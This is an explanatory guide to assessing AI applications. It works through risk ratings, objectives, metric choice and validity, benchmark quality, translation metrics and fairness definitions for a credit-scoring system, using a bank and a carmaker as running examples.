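| Data protection | Disclosure of personal, licensed or business data | Market forecasts from freely available data | Processing patient files |

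If a dimension is rated low, the assessor examines it no further because it has no significant risks. The exception is functional safety, which the assessor still examines if the developer relies on the AI component to detect unusable inputs, even when safety and security as a whole is rated low. Detecting a blinded camera, for example, helps only if the rest of the system then responds safely.

The need for reliability can never be rated low. If wrong outputs did almost no harm, the owner could replace the application with a random generator, and nobody would need to assess it. The other dimensions also depend on a minimum of reliability. For example, there is little point in checking how well a bank explains its decisions if those decisions are random.

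The two examples could receive these ratings:

| Dimension | Credit-scoring system | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | High: it controls access to loans | High: a group that it misses more often faces a greater risk of injury |
| Autonomy and control | Medium: a refusal limits what applicants can do, but they can ask for a human review or try another bank | High: nobody in the car may be watching when it misses somebody |
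| Transparency | High: the EU's AI Act sets transparency requirements for credit scoring of individuals | Medium: nobody needs an explanation during the drive, but engineers must be able to investigate a miss |
| Reliability | High: errors cost the bank money and leave some borrowers with debts they cannot repay | High: a missed pedestrian may die |
| Safety and security | Medium: it cannot injure anyone, but a month of manipulated approvals could cost up to €6 million | High: a malfunction can injure people inside and outside the car |
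| Data protection | High: it processes account information | High: a stolen model would help attackers find inputs that fool it |

Some of these ratings are open to dispute. The catalogue separates "high" from "very high" financial damage without naming amounts, so a loss of €6 million may justify a medium rating at a large bank and a high one at a small bank. The detector's fairness rating is also debatable. The catalogue reserves "high" for control over essential services and for decisions with a wide-ranging effect on personal rights, while the detector only marks where people are. However, the catalogue also counts poorer performance for some groups as discrimination, and in this application poorer performance can lead to deaths.

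### From ratings to objectives

The *risk analysis* of the remaining dimensions is more detailed than the rating and also considers how often the damage could occur. The developer starts from the catalogue's lists of risks and has to add any that they omit. The *objectives* then set the acceptable residual risk.

For fairness, the bank first identifies the groups that the system might disadvantage. It then decides which differences in treatment are justified. In the insurance example from Poretschkin and colleagues, age can justify a different premium, although gender cannot. The bank can justify using income and existing debts, would have to argue for age, and cannot use ethnic origin. Its objective might be:

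> No applicant has a lower chance of getting a loan because of a characteristic that the bank is not allowed to consider. Remaining differences between groups are acceptable if they reflect differences in ability to repay and the bank has found no equally accurate model that reduces them.

For reliability in standard cases, the carmaker might write:

> The detector reports pedestrians in the car's path early enough for the car to stop. The remaining misses are acceptable if they cause fewer serious injuries per kilometre than attentive human drivers do on the same streets.

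Neither objective contains a metric yet, but the developer can use each one to justify the choice of a metric. An assessor can also challenge the objectives. For example, the carmaker's comparison uses an average, so the detector could meet the objective while being worse than human drivers at noticing children. The carmaker therefore needs a separate fairness objective.

Carmakers carry out a similar exercise, the hazard analysis required by ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers combine a malfunction with a driving situation, such as a failed camera on a city street. They rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are, and engineers give each hazard a safety goal, much like an objective in the catalogue. A companion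 standard, ISO 21448, covers cases in which nothing is broken but the system performs too poorly, such as a network that fails to detect a pedestrian.

The protection requirements analysis is cruder than a hazard analysis because it leaves out how often a situation arises, but it covers harms that a hazard analysis omits, such as discrimination and the disclosure of personal data. The carmaker can reuse its hazard analysis for safety and security, where Poretschkin and colleagues also require developers to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a person in the driver's seat falling asleep and missing the warning to take over.

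### How these steps go wrong

A badly drawn system boundary can leave a hazard out of the assessment. Suppose the carmaker assesses only the neural network and leaves out the consistency check, which reports a pedestrian only after the network has detected one in six images in a row. At ten images a second, the sixth image comes half a second after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time. The network passes its tests, but the application is too late in reporting a child who runs into the road. An assessor can find such gaps by tracing an imagined accident from the camera to the injury and noting who has checked each step. Comparing the network's output with the application's output on the same video would also reveal the delay.

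Developers may also choose a rating to save work. The temptation is greatest when they are choosing between low and medium, because a medium rating already requires them to examine every risk area. A carmaker could, for example, rate fairness low on the grounds that the detector makes no decisions about people. Developers using the MISSION KI standard may also be tempted to choose medium over high, since a high rating requires the top grade, an A, according to the OECD. An assessor should be suspicious if the developer justifies a rating by citing safeguards or the likelihood of a failure rather than the possible harm, or gives low ratings where it has little evidence. Assessors can spot such cases more easily if they write down their own ratings before reading the developer's.

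A similar example in the catalogue is not enough to justify a risk rating. The catalogue rates personalised advertising as low risk for fairness, but a system that shows job advertisements mainly to men affects who applies.

Harms to people who are not users are easy to miss. The AI profile covers the people who operate or supervise the application but has no separate question about others it might harm, although later steps consider "affected persons". The detector's users sit in the car, but its errors can also harm pedestrians and the people in the car behind, who may crash into it if a false alarm makes it brake. Brunner and colleagues start their framework by identifying the stakeholders, which is a sensible addition. An assessor can list everyone who appears in the inputs or could be affected by an error, and check whether the risk analysis mentions them.

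Finally, the domain may remain unstated. *Setting AI in context* (2022), an interview study at an automotive supplier, found that assumptions about the operating context went undocumented and that the developers of the driving functions were too little involved in defining it. The study covers a single company, but the problem can easily arise wherever different teams collect the data, train the model and test it. An assessor can give each team the same twenty borderline images and ask which ones the detector should handle. If the answers differ, the teams have been assuming different domains.

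A developer may also define the domain as whatever the training data contain, or as whatever the model gets right. Dario and colleagues distinguish the two, because a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. If the developer narrows the domain to the inputs the model gets right, no failure can count against the model. The assessor should therefore ask for a description of the domain dated before the tests and compare it with the final one. If "pedestrians" has become "pedestrians without umbrellas", the carmaker has to show how the car will avoid people with umbrellas.

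## From an objective to a justified metric

The bank and the carmaker each have to choose metrics to check whether their applications meet their objectives. There are usually many candidates, and the choice can determine whether an application passes.

Software engineers have an established method for this called *goal-question-metric*, which Victor Basili and David Weiss developed in the early 1980s while studying software errors at NASA. A team first writes down its goal, stating what it is examining, why, and from whose point of view. It then lists the questions it must answer to know whether it has reached the goal, and only afterwards looks for metrics it can use to answer them. This order keeps the team from starting with whatever numbers its tools already produce.

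The bank's goal might be to judge, from the lending department's point of view, how well the system separates borrowers who will repay from those who won't.

| Question | Candidate metric | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do borrowers who later default get higher probabilities than those who repay? | AUROC: the chance that a random defaulter has a higher probability than a random repayer | Whether the probabilities are correct |
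| Do about 7 in 100 borrowers with a probability of 7% default? | Calibration error: the gap between predicted and actual default rates | Whether the model can tell borrowers apart |
| How much do wrong decisions cost? | Expected cost per application | Who bears the cost |

If the developer halved every predicted default probability, the AUROC would stay the same, but the bank would approve many more people under its fixed rules. A model that gives everybody the average default rate is well calibrated but useless for identifying who is more likely to default.

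The method links metrics to a goal but does not say which of several candidates is best. For that, a developer can go through five steps:

1. State the property in the terms of the application. "Good at finding defects" might become "few defective parts reach a customer".
2. List candidate metrics, including those that others use for similar tasks.
3. Compare each candidate with the cost of the different errors, the balance of the classes and the unit that matters.
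4. Choose several metrics that fail in different ways.
5. Record what none of them captures.

### A detector that finds nothing

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts a day, of which 1% are defective. A detector that labels every part "no defect" is correct for 9,900 parts but misses all 100 defective ones. A second detector finds 90 of the defective parts but also rejects 300 good ones.

| Metric | What it counts | Always "no defect" | Second detector |
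|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all parts classified correctly | 99% | 96.9% |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of defective parts found | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of good parts accepted | 100% | 97% |
| Precision | Share of rejected parts that are defective | Undefined | 23% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 93.5% |

The useless detector ranks first on accuracy because good parts outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1 and accuracy weights both kinds of error equally. A developer can correct for the equal weighting by assigning a cost to each kind of error. If a missed defect costs €200 and a false alarm €5, the useless detector costs the factory €2.00 per part and the other detector €0.35.

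The second detector prevents 90 missed defects but adds 300 false alarms, so it is worth having only if a missed defect costs more than 3.3 times as much as a false alarm. For cheap plastic clips, the factory might do better without it. Balanced accuracy would favour the second detector whatever the two errors cost, so it is not automatically the right replacement for accuracy.

The mix of parts in the test also affects precision. If the tester uses equal numbers of good and defective parts, the second detector's precision rises from 23% to 97%, although its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A manager who has read only the 97% won't expect about three out of four rejected parts to be good when the detector is in use.

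Next comes the unit. Suppose the factory photographs each part from five sides and rejects it if any of the images triggers an alarm. With false alarms on 1% of images, and assuming that these are independent, the system rejects

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of good parts. The factory pays for rejected parts, so it should count parts. Similarly, a pedestrian who crosses the road appears in dozens of images, but the carmaker needs to know whether the detector reported that person in time.

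The factory might settle on sensitivity, precision and expected cost, but these don't distinguish between kinds of defect. Suppose ten of the 100 defective parts have cracks and the others have scratches. The second detector could miss every crack and find every scratch without changing any number in the table. The developer can count cracks separately but can't do the same for kinds of defect that nobody has seen yet, and should record this as a limit of the test.

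### What the Fraunhofer catalogue asks developers to justify

For reliability, Poretschkin and colleagues list common metrics for six kinds of task, such as classification and ranking. The developer must state which metrics the assessment will use and why they reflect what the application needs. If none come from the list, the developer must explain why. Accuracy is on the list, but the factory's developer must still show that it suits a task with 1% defects. The developer must also justify the target intervals, given the context and how critical the task is.

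The catalogue sets no universal thresholds, because the right value depends on the application. It follows the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing the security of IT products, by starting with a risk analysis and deriving the requirements from it. The drawback is that two assessors may accept different targets for similar products.

If the model has a *loss function*, the developer has to justify that as well. Training adjusts the model step by step to reduce the value of this formula on the training data. A performance metric measures how well the model does on validation or test data and is not used in training. The same formula can serve both purposes, and the catalogue lists squared error as both a loss function and a performance metric.

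The training loss and the assessment metric often have to differ, because many learning algorithms need a formula that responds to small changes in the model. Cross-entropy, a common loss function for classifiers, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If one model gives a defective part a 51% probability of being defective and another gives it 99%, their losses are 0.67 and 0.01. With a cut-off at 50%, both models classify the part correctly, so their accuracy is the same. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the factory will reject the right parts. The loss is mainly useful to an assessor as a warning, because a much lower loss on the training data than on the test data suggests that the model has memorised its examples.

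If an objective cannot be expressed in numbers, the catalogue allows a purely qualitative criterion. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that something is always lost when developers turn a requirement such as "customer satisfaction" into a metric. When nobody can calculate how well the test data cover the application domain, as may happen on open streets, they also accept a reasoned argument that the data cover it.

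A qualitative criterion is right for a property that is simply present or absent, such as a loan officer's power to overturn a refusal. It is also better than a misleading number. If the bank wants refused applicants to understand the decision, the word count of its letters is a poor metric because short letters can be baffling. A better criterion is that each letter names the main reasons for the refusal and what the applicant could change. Two assessors who read the same letter should be able to agree on whether it meets this criterion.

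### Whether the number measures the property

A metric can suit the costs, the classes and the unit but still measure the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow the social scientists' distinction between a *construct*, a property that nobody can observe directly, and its *operationalisation*, the way of inferring it from observable things. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the resulting numbers are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct.

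Their most telling example comes from American health care, where several models select patients with complex health problems for programmes that offer extra help. The models were supposed to find the patients who most needed care, but many predicted the cost of care instead. Black patients had often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their past costs were lower. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Such a model could predict costs perfectly and still choose the wrong people, and testing it against recorded costs would not reveal the fault.

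Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. The bank could apply them to its own data, in which "unable to repay" means being at least three months behind on payments in the first year.

| Aspect | Question | The bank's definition of default |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | People who fall three months behind usually do have money problems |
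| Content validity | Does it cover the whole property and nothing else? | It misses people who repay only by borrowing elsewhere |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measurements of the same property? | The bank can compare it with missed payments to other lenders |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | Some customers forget to update a payment order |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Defaulters should become insolvent more often in later years |
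| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know about the property? | Defaults should rise after a large local employer closes |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Refused applicants may turn to more expensive lenders |

Agreement between two metrics can mislead if both have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Several of these tools count arrests instead of crimes, so their scores would probably agree, but that would not show that any of them measures crime. Similarly, if the factory's inspectors overlook hairline cracks when they label the test images, no metric calculated from those labels will account for the cracks.

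The numbers must also be repeatable. A model based on pupils' test scores scored one experienced New York teacher's effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the score was probably measuring something other than effectiveness.

For Jacobs and Wallach, validity is a matter of degree, and a claim of validity needs supporting reasons. People also disagree about what fairness means, so an argument over fairness metrics may be about values.

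### What 445 benchmarks measure

The same questions apply to benchmarks, since developers often cite them as evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. From these, 29 experts chose 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each: what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its makers concluded.

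Almost every article had a weakness in at least one of these areas:

- 78.2% defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks
- 12.3% took all their test items from whatever data were readily available, and another 27% did so in part
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models
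- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measurement

A school mathematics exam illustrates the problem with readily available data. Its numbers are chosen to suit pupils without calculators, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model does arithmetic with large numbers.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the ability they want to measure, isolate it from other skills, choose representative items and disclose the limits of reused data. They also recommend checking whether models have already seen the questions, using statistics, analysing the errors and explaining why the benchmark is valid. An assessor can turn each of these eight recommendations into a question for a developer who submits a benchmark score.

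The percentages are imprecise, because usually only one expert judged each article, and when Bean and colleagues had 46 articles reviewed twice, agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which are among those that buyers are most likely to see. But the gaps are too large for reviewer disagreement to explain. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still finds that construct validity gets little attention in AI evaluation.

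Researchers have begun to test validity quantitatively. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes that, across models, scores on several mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other abilities. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to language models that grade generated text.

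### Deriving metrics from a description of the problem

Medical imaging has the most developed procedure for choosing metrics, a three-step framework set out in *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022). The paper found that researchers often chose a metric because earlier papers had used it, even where it did not reflect what doctors or biologists needed.

First, the user describes the problem in a *problem fingerprint*, a list of properties that matter for the choice of metric. Some concern the purpose, for example whether exact outlines are important. A radiotherapist needs them to aim the beam, while a biologist who tracks moving cells may care more about the cells' centres. The two could use identical neural networks but would need different metrics. Other properties describe the objects in the image (whether they are tiny), the data (whether some classes are rare)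 and the output (whether the model gives a score or only a label).

The fingerprint also specifies the category of the problem: labelling whole images, finding objects, marking the pixels that belong to a class, or marking the pixels of each separate object. Choosing the wrong category can undermine every later step. Suppose an image of a part shows a scratch of 10,000 pixels and five cracks of 20 pixels each. A system that marks only the scratch has found 10,000 of 10,100 defective pixels, or 99%, but only one of the six defects.

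In the second step, the user follows a decision tree from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. For the factory, which labels whole images, the tree would lead to expected cost, because the two errors differ in severity. It would add a metric for the defective class alone, such as the Fβ score, which combines precision and sensitivity and lets the user weight one more heavily. It would also add AUROC, which does not depend on a single cut-off, and a calibration metric if anyone relies on the probabilities. The pedestrian detector would follow a different path that excludes accuracy, specificity and AUROC, because these require counting correct rejections and an image contains endless places without a pedestrian.

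The third step is to apply the metrics to the data. If one hospital supplies 50 images per patient and another supplies two, a plain average over all images will mainly reflect the first hospital's patients.

Maier-Hein and colleagues say the purpose should determine the metric, which can then guide the choice of loss function. They reject the common practice of choosing a metric to match the loss function. They also recommend using several metrics from different families, since a single one rarely covers everything that matters.

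A consortium of 73 experts developed the framework through five workshops and nine surveys, and each part needed the agreement of more than 75%. That is good evidence that the advice is sensible, but not proof. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently knows the "best" metrics for a problem, so they had nothing to check the recommendations against and instead tried the framework on biological and medical cases. An assessor outside medicine can borrow the questions with some confidence, since few are specific to medicine. But the framework covers only tasks that sort images, objects or pixels into categories, so it does not apply to the bank's tables.

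A companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), catalogues the errors the framework is meant to prevent, and the consortium has published code for all the metrics. Researchers have been slow to change their habits, and *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) still treats non-standard metric definitions as a problem. It advises researchers to set the definitions and settings before the analysis, report every later change, and state how they intend readers to interpret each metric. The same record of changes would be useful in a Fraunhofer file.

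### How the translation example aged

The catalogue's example of BLEU targets for social media posts and medical letters is now outdated. BLEU counts how many short sequences of words a machine translation shares with a human one, and penalises translations that are too short. A good translation in different words therefore scores badly, while a translated medical letter that changes 5 mg to 50 mg scores almost as well as a correct one, because only one word is wrong.

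Researchers now judge translation metrics by how closely their scores match human ratings. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs the main comparison. Its 2022 results, cited in *HydraQE* (2026), had the subtitle "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust". By 2025, the comparison included BLEU only as a baseline. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For most languages, annotators marked the errors in each translation and rated it from 0% (broken) to 100% (perfect). For two language pairs, they also sorted the errors by type, and a formula subtracted one point for each minor error and five for each major one. The organisers then compared 48 automatic scorers with these ratings.

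Large language models were best at telling which of two translation systems was better overall, but three older methods did best on individual passages. One of these was chrF, which is similar to BLEU but compares sequences of characters. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and cannot fully explain it. A hospital may therefore need one metric to choose a translation system and another to catch badly translated letters.

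For 2026, the organisers relied even more on people. WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary ranking from automatic scores. The annotators compare several translations side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, tested this method on English-to-Japanese translations by 12 models and found it faster and more consistent than rating each translation alone. In a separate task, WMT (2026) ranks automatic scorers by their correlation with these human scores. *Hy-MT3* (2026) lists the findings with the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

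A developer who set a BLEU target for medical letters today would have to show that BLEU scores agree with expert readers' judgements of such letters. Having the experts mark the errors in a sample would be simpler.

### Optimising for one number

Even a good metric stops being a good guide to what it measured when people use it as a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. For example, the factory's developer could switch off the second detector and raise its accuracy from 96.9% to 99%.

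This can happen in machine translation, where some systems produce many versions of a sentence and keep the one that an automatic metric scores highest. If there are 20 versions of equal quality, and the metric's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's score will be about 9 points too high on average, because the system selects for lucky errors as well as quality. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour such systems for this reason, and said that a human ranking would replace it.

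Switching to another metric for the final test helps less than one might expect. If the second metric's errors have the same spread as the first's and a correlation of 0.8 with them, its score for the winner will still be about 7 points too high. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found in practice that using the same or related metrics for tuning and testing strongly distorted the scores of individual translations, even on metrics that nobody had optimised directly.

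The remedy is to test with something whose errors are unrelated. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric only to select translations, evaluates the results with five others, and includes human ratings of the English-to-Japanese translations.

Poretschkin and colleagues recommend considering as many performance metrics as possible, so that developers do not optimise for a single one. This makes it harder to hide a weakness, but it also gives a developer more results to choose from afterwards. If the bank calculates twenty metrics, a few will probably look good by chance. It should name in advance the two or three it will use to decide whether the criterion is met, and report the rest as background. It should also calculate those two or three on loans that nobody used to build or tune the model, because a test set that developers consult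 after every change gradually becomes part of the training.

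## Choosing a fairness metric for a credit decision

The catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues lists 19 definitions of fairness in an appendix, and a bank often can't meet one without failing another. The bank therefore has to justify its fairness metric in more detail than its accuracy metric. Once it has decided which groups are at risk and which differences are justified, it chooses a formal definition, a metric and a target interval. It then makes the same three choices for the training data.

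### Groups and justified differences

The catalogue starts from the characteristics in Germany's General Equal Treatment Act: ethnic origin or nationality, gender, religion or ideology, disability, age and sexual identity. The developer checks which matter for the application and adds others. The bank might add people who immigrated two or three years ago, because their credit records are short. The bank also has to define the combinations it will examine, such as women under 25.

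The bank's objective rules out ethnic origin as a reason for a decision. Removing ethnic origin from the inputs isn't enough, because other inputs, such as the language an applicant speaks at home, can stand in for it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) constructed two cases, one where the score relies on such a stand-in and one where it relies on wealth. The two cases have identical statistics, so no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can tell them apart. The bank therefore also needs a qualitative criterion, for example that a reviewer has found a reason, other than a link to a protected group, why each input predicts repayment.

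### Six definitions, one set of decisions

Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 800 applicants would repay, compared with 600 in group B. The system approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved / refused | 720 / 80 | 540 / 60 |
| Would not repay: approved / refused | 40 / 160 | 80 / 320 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
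| Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 87.1% |

In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means the bank approves the loan, *Y* = 1 means the applicant would repay, and *S* is the estimated probability of repayment.

| Definition | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D=1 ∣ A) = P(D=1 ∣ B) | Fails: 76% and 62% |
| Equal opportunity | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, A) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, B) | Holds: 90% in both |
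| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, A) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, B) | Holds: 90% and 20% in both |
| Predictive parity | P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, A) = P(Y=1 ∣ D=1, B) | Fails: 94.7% and 87.1% |
| Calibration within groups | P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, A) = P(Y=1 ∣ S=s, B) = s, for every s | Depends on the scores |
| Individual fairness | P(D=1 ∣ x) and P(D=1 ∣ x′) differ by at most d(x, x′) | Depends on the individuals |

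In the last row, *x* and *x′* are two applicants and *d* measures how different they are in ways that matter for the loan.

### Why the definitions conflict

Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the approval rate among these people, and *f* the approval rate among the others. The group's overall approval rate is

*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*.

Equalised odds requires the same *t* and *f* in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, their approval rates can then match only if *t* = *f*, which means the system is equally likely to approve people who would repay and people who would not. A useful system therefore cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds when *p* differs.

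The share of approved applicants who repay is *v* = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), which gives

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relation to study tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. In the bank's case, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B. If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups, *f* has to be 2.7 times as high in A as in B, unless nobody who gets a loan defaults. For example, the bank could keep *t* at 90% and raise *v* in group B to 94.7%, but only by cutting *f* there from 20% to 7.5%. That would require a much better model for group B, and equalised odds would no longer hold.

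Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals its repayment rate, 80% or 60%. Suppose that people who would repay have the same average score *x* in both groups, and that the others have the same average score *y*. Then

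0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.8
0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.6.

The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Accepting small deviations doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the two groups' repayment rates are nearly equal.

This theorem concerns average scores, so calibrated scores can still satisfy equalised odds at a single cut-off. In group A, the system could give every approved applicant a score of 94.7% and every refused applicant 33.3%. In group B, the scores could be 87.1% and 15.8%. These scores match the actual repayment rates, so they are calibrated, and a cut-off at 50% produces exactly the decisions in the example. But the average score of people who would repay is 88.6% in A and 80.0% in B. If the bank used the scores to set interest rates, reliable borrowers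 in B would pay more on average. The AI profile excludes that use, and this is a good reason to keep it excluded.

### Which definition suits a loan

Demographic parity doesn't depend on repayment records, and it suits a policy that aims to widen access to credit. But to approve 76% of group B, the bank would have to lend to 760 people, and only 600 people in the group would repay. Even if the system identified every reliable borrower, at least 160 loans would go to people who would not repay, twice as many as now. If the bank picked the 140 extra borrowers at random from those it now refuses, about 198 loans would go to people who would not repay. If the bank instead lowered group A's approval rate to 62%, it would refuse at least 180 people who would repay. Hardt and colleagues add that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in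 the other.

Equal opportunity protects people who would repay, but sets no limit on lending to those who would not. The bank could approve 60% of the people in group B who would not repay and still satisfy equal opportunity. About 31% of the group's borrowers would then default. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) prefers equalised odds because approval isn't always better for the applicant. *The more the merrier* (2025) also recommends equalised odds, on the grounds that a default hurts the customer more than the bank.

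Predictive parity appeals to lenders because loans to both groups are equally safe, and the bank can check this on its own loans. But the bank can learn little from it about the people it refuses. If the bank approved only 360 of the reliable applicants in group B and 20 of the others, 94.7% of its borrowers in B would repay, as in group A. However, it would refuse 40% of the people in B who would repay, compared with 10% in A.

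Calibration within groups matters because the bank's fixed rules treat all applicants with the same estimated probability alike. It is a useful second requirement, but it doesn't limit how often the bank refuses reliable applicants.

Individual fairness comes closest to an applicant's own complaint, that somebody just like them got the loan. A measure of similarity is hard to choose, because people who disagree about fairness will also disagree about who is similar. Counterfactual fairness is a simpler, related metric, under which the decision should stay the same if only a protected characteristic were different. The bank can partly test this by changing an applicant's age and scoring the form again, but rescoring misses the effect of other inputs that stand in for age.

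For this bank, equalised odds fits the objective best, but a system that predicts one group well may have to become less accurate for that group to match the other. Hardt and colleagues calculated the effect on profit using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate cut-offs for each racial group. Equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. They counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan, so the ranking is more useful to the bank than the percentages. The bank also can't copy the separate cut-offs, because its objective forbids using ethnic origin in decisions.

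The other drawback is that the bank doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. If 120 of those refused in group B would have repaid, instead of 60, the approval rate among the group's reliable applicants would be 82% (540 of 660), not 90%. Credit bureau records can show whether some refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Approving a random tenth of refused applicants (62 people) would give better data, but about 48 of them would default.

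*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) includes conditional statistical parity, a definition that avoids this problem. It compares approval rates among applicants with similar values for chosen characteristics, such as income and debts. The bank can use it as a cross-check, provided those characteristics justify a difference in approval rates.

### When repayment records reflect discrimination

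Equalised odds uses repayment records as the ground truth. Suppose that, of the 400 people in group B who would not repay, 100 would default only because the bank charges their group higher interest. On equal terms, 700 people in B would repay. The system approves 540 of the original 600 and, at the 20% rate, 20 of the other 100. That is 560 of 700, or 80%, compared with 90% in group A, a gap that the test on recorded outcomes does not show.

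One reply is that lenders record missed payments more reliably than police record crimes. Chouldechova raises the problem of missing records for reoffending, citing figures in which American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, but a bank sees every missed payment on its own loans. This is a good answer to worries about missing records, but not to worries about unequal interest rates or low incomes caused by discrimination in hiring.

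The bank could instead use demographic parity, which needs no records. This would overcorrect, because the repayment rates would be 80% and 70% even on equal terms. It would also leave the high interest rates in place, so the 100 people would still default. The bank should equalise the terms first and then collect new records.

Defenders of equalised odds also argue that a loan somebody can't repay harms that person, whatever the reason they can't repay it. Critics can answer that refusing the loan prolongs the disadvantage. A bank can't use a metric to decide how much of this disadvantage it should correct. But it can compare how it sets interest rates, grants payment holidays and collects debts for each group, and recalculate its metric under different assumptions about the records.

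### How lenders and applicants choose

American lenders have tested for discrimination for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists described this testing. Common tests compare groups' approval rates or average scores, which is closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. When lenders find a gap, they look for a less discriminatory model or a business justification. Some lenders train thousands of models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best, while others accept no loss of performance.

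Interviewees said regulators had set no metric or threshold. One lender compared each group's predicted defaults with its past defaults and rated a model low-risk if it didn't widen the difference between groups. That lender would accept predictions of 20% and 40% in the example without asking what caused the gap. Testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics. Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from smaller lenders, where practice may be weaker.

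The interviewees said they did this work mainly because regulators inspected it. That pressure has since weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed liability for *disparate impact*, meaning unjustified differences in outcome, from its main lending regulation. The Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). On 29 October, two organisations sued over the Bureau's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

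Practice is less settled outside lending. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025), a study based on interviews with 26 software practitioners, found that some at first confused fairness with accuracy and that teams often put deadlines ahead of fairness. In the example, accuracy is 88% for group A and 86% for group B, so a team that checked only accuracy would see little difference between the groups.

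Potential applicants choose differently again. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to choose metrics for a credit-rating model. Counterfactual fairness was the most frequent choice, and nobody chose demographic parity. Twenty participants used different metrics for different characteristics. The sample is too small to represent the public, but the results are a reason for the bank to ask its own customers before it settles on a definition.

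### The target interval and the size of the groups

The example system passes one common threshold and fails another. Under the American test for adverse impact, which *AgentFairBench* (2026) applies to AI agents, a group's approval rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. Group B's rate is 82% of the highest, so the system passes. Another common rule allows approval rates to differ by up to ten percentage points, and the system fails because the difference is 14 points. Both rules concern demographic parity, so neither gives the bank a target for equalised odds.

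The bank might allow a gap of five percentage points in either approval rate, which would mean up to 30 extra refusals among the 600 people in group B who would repay. Participants in Luo and colleagues' study were stricter, and those who chose equalised odds for foreign workers allowed a gap of 3.2% on average.

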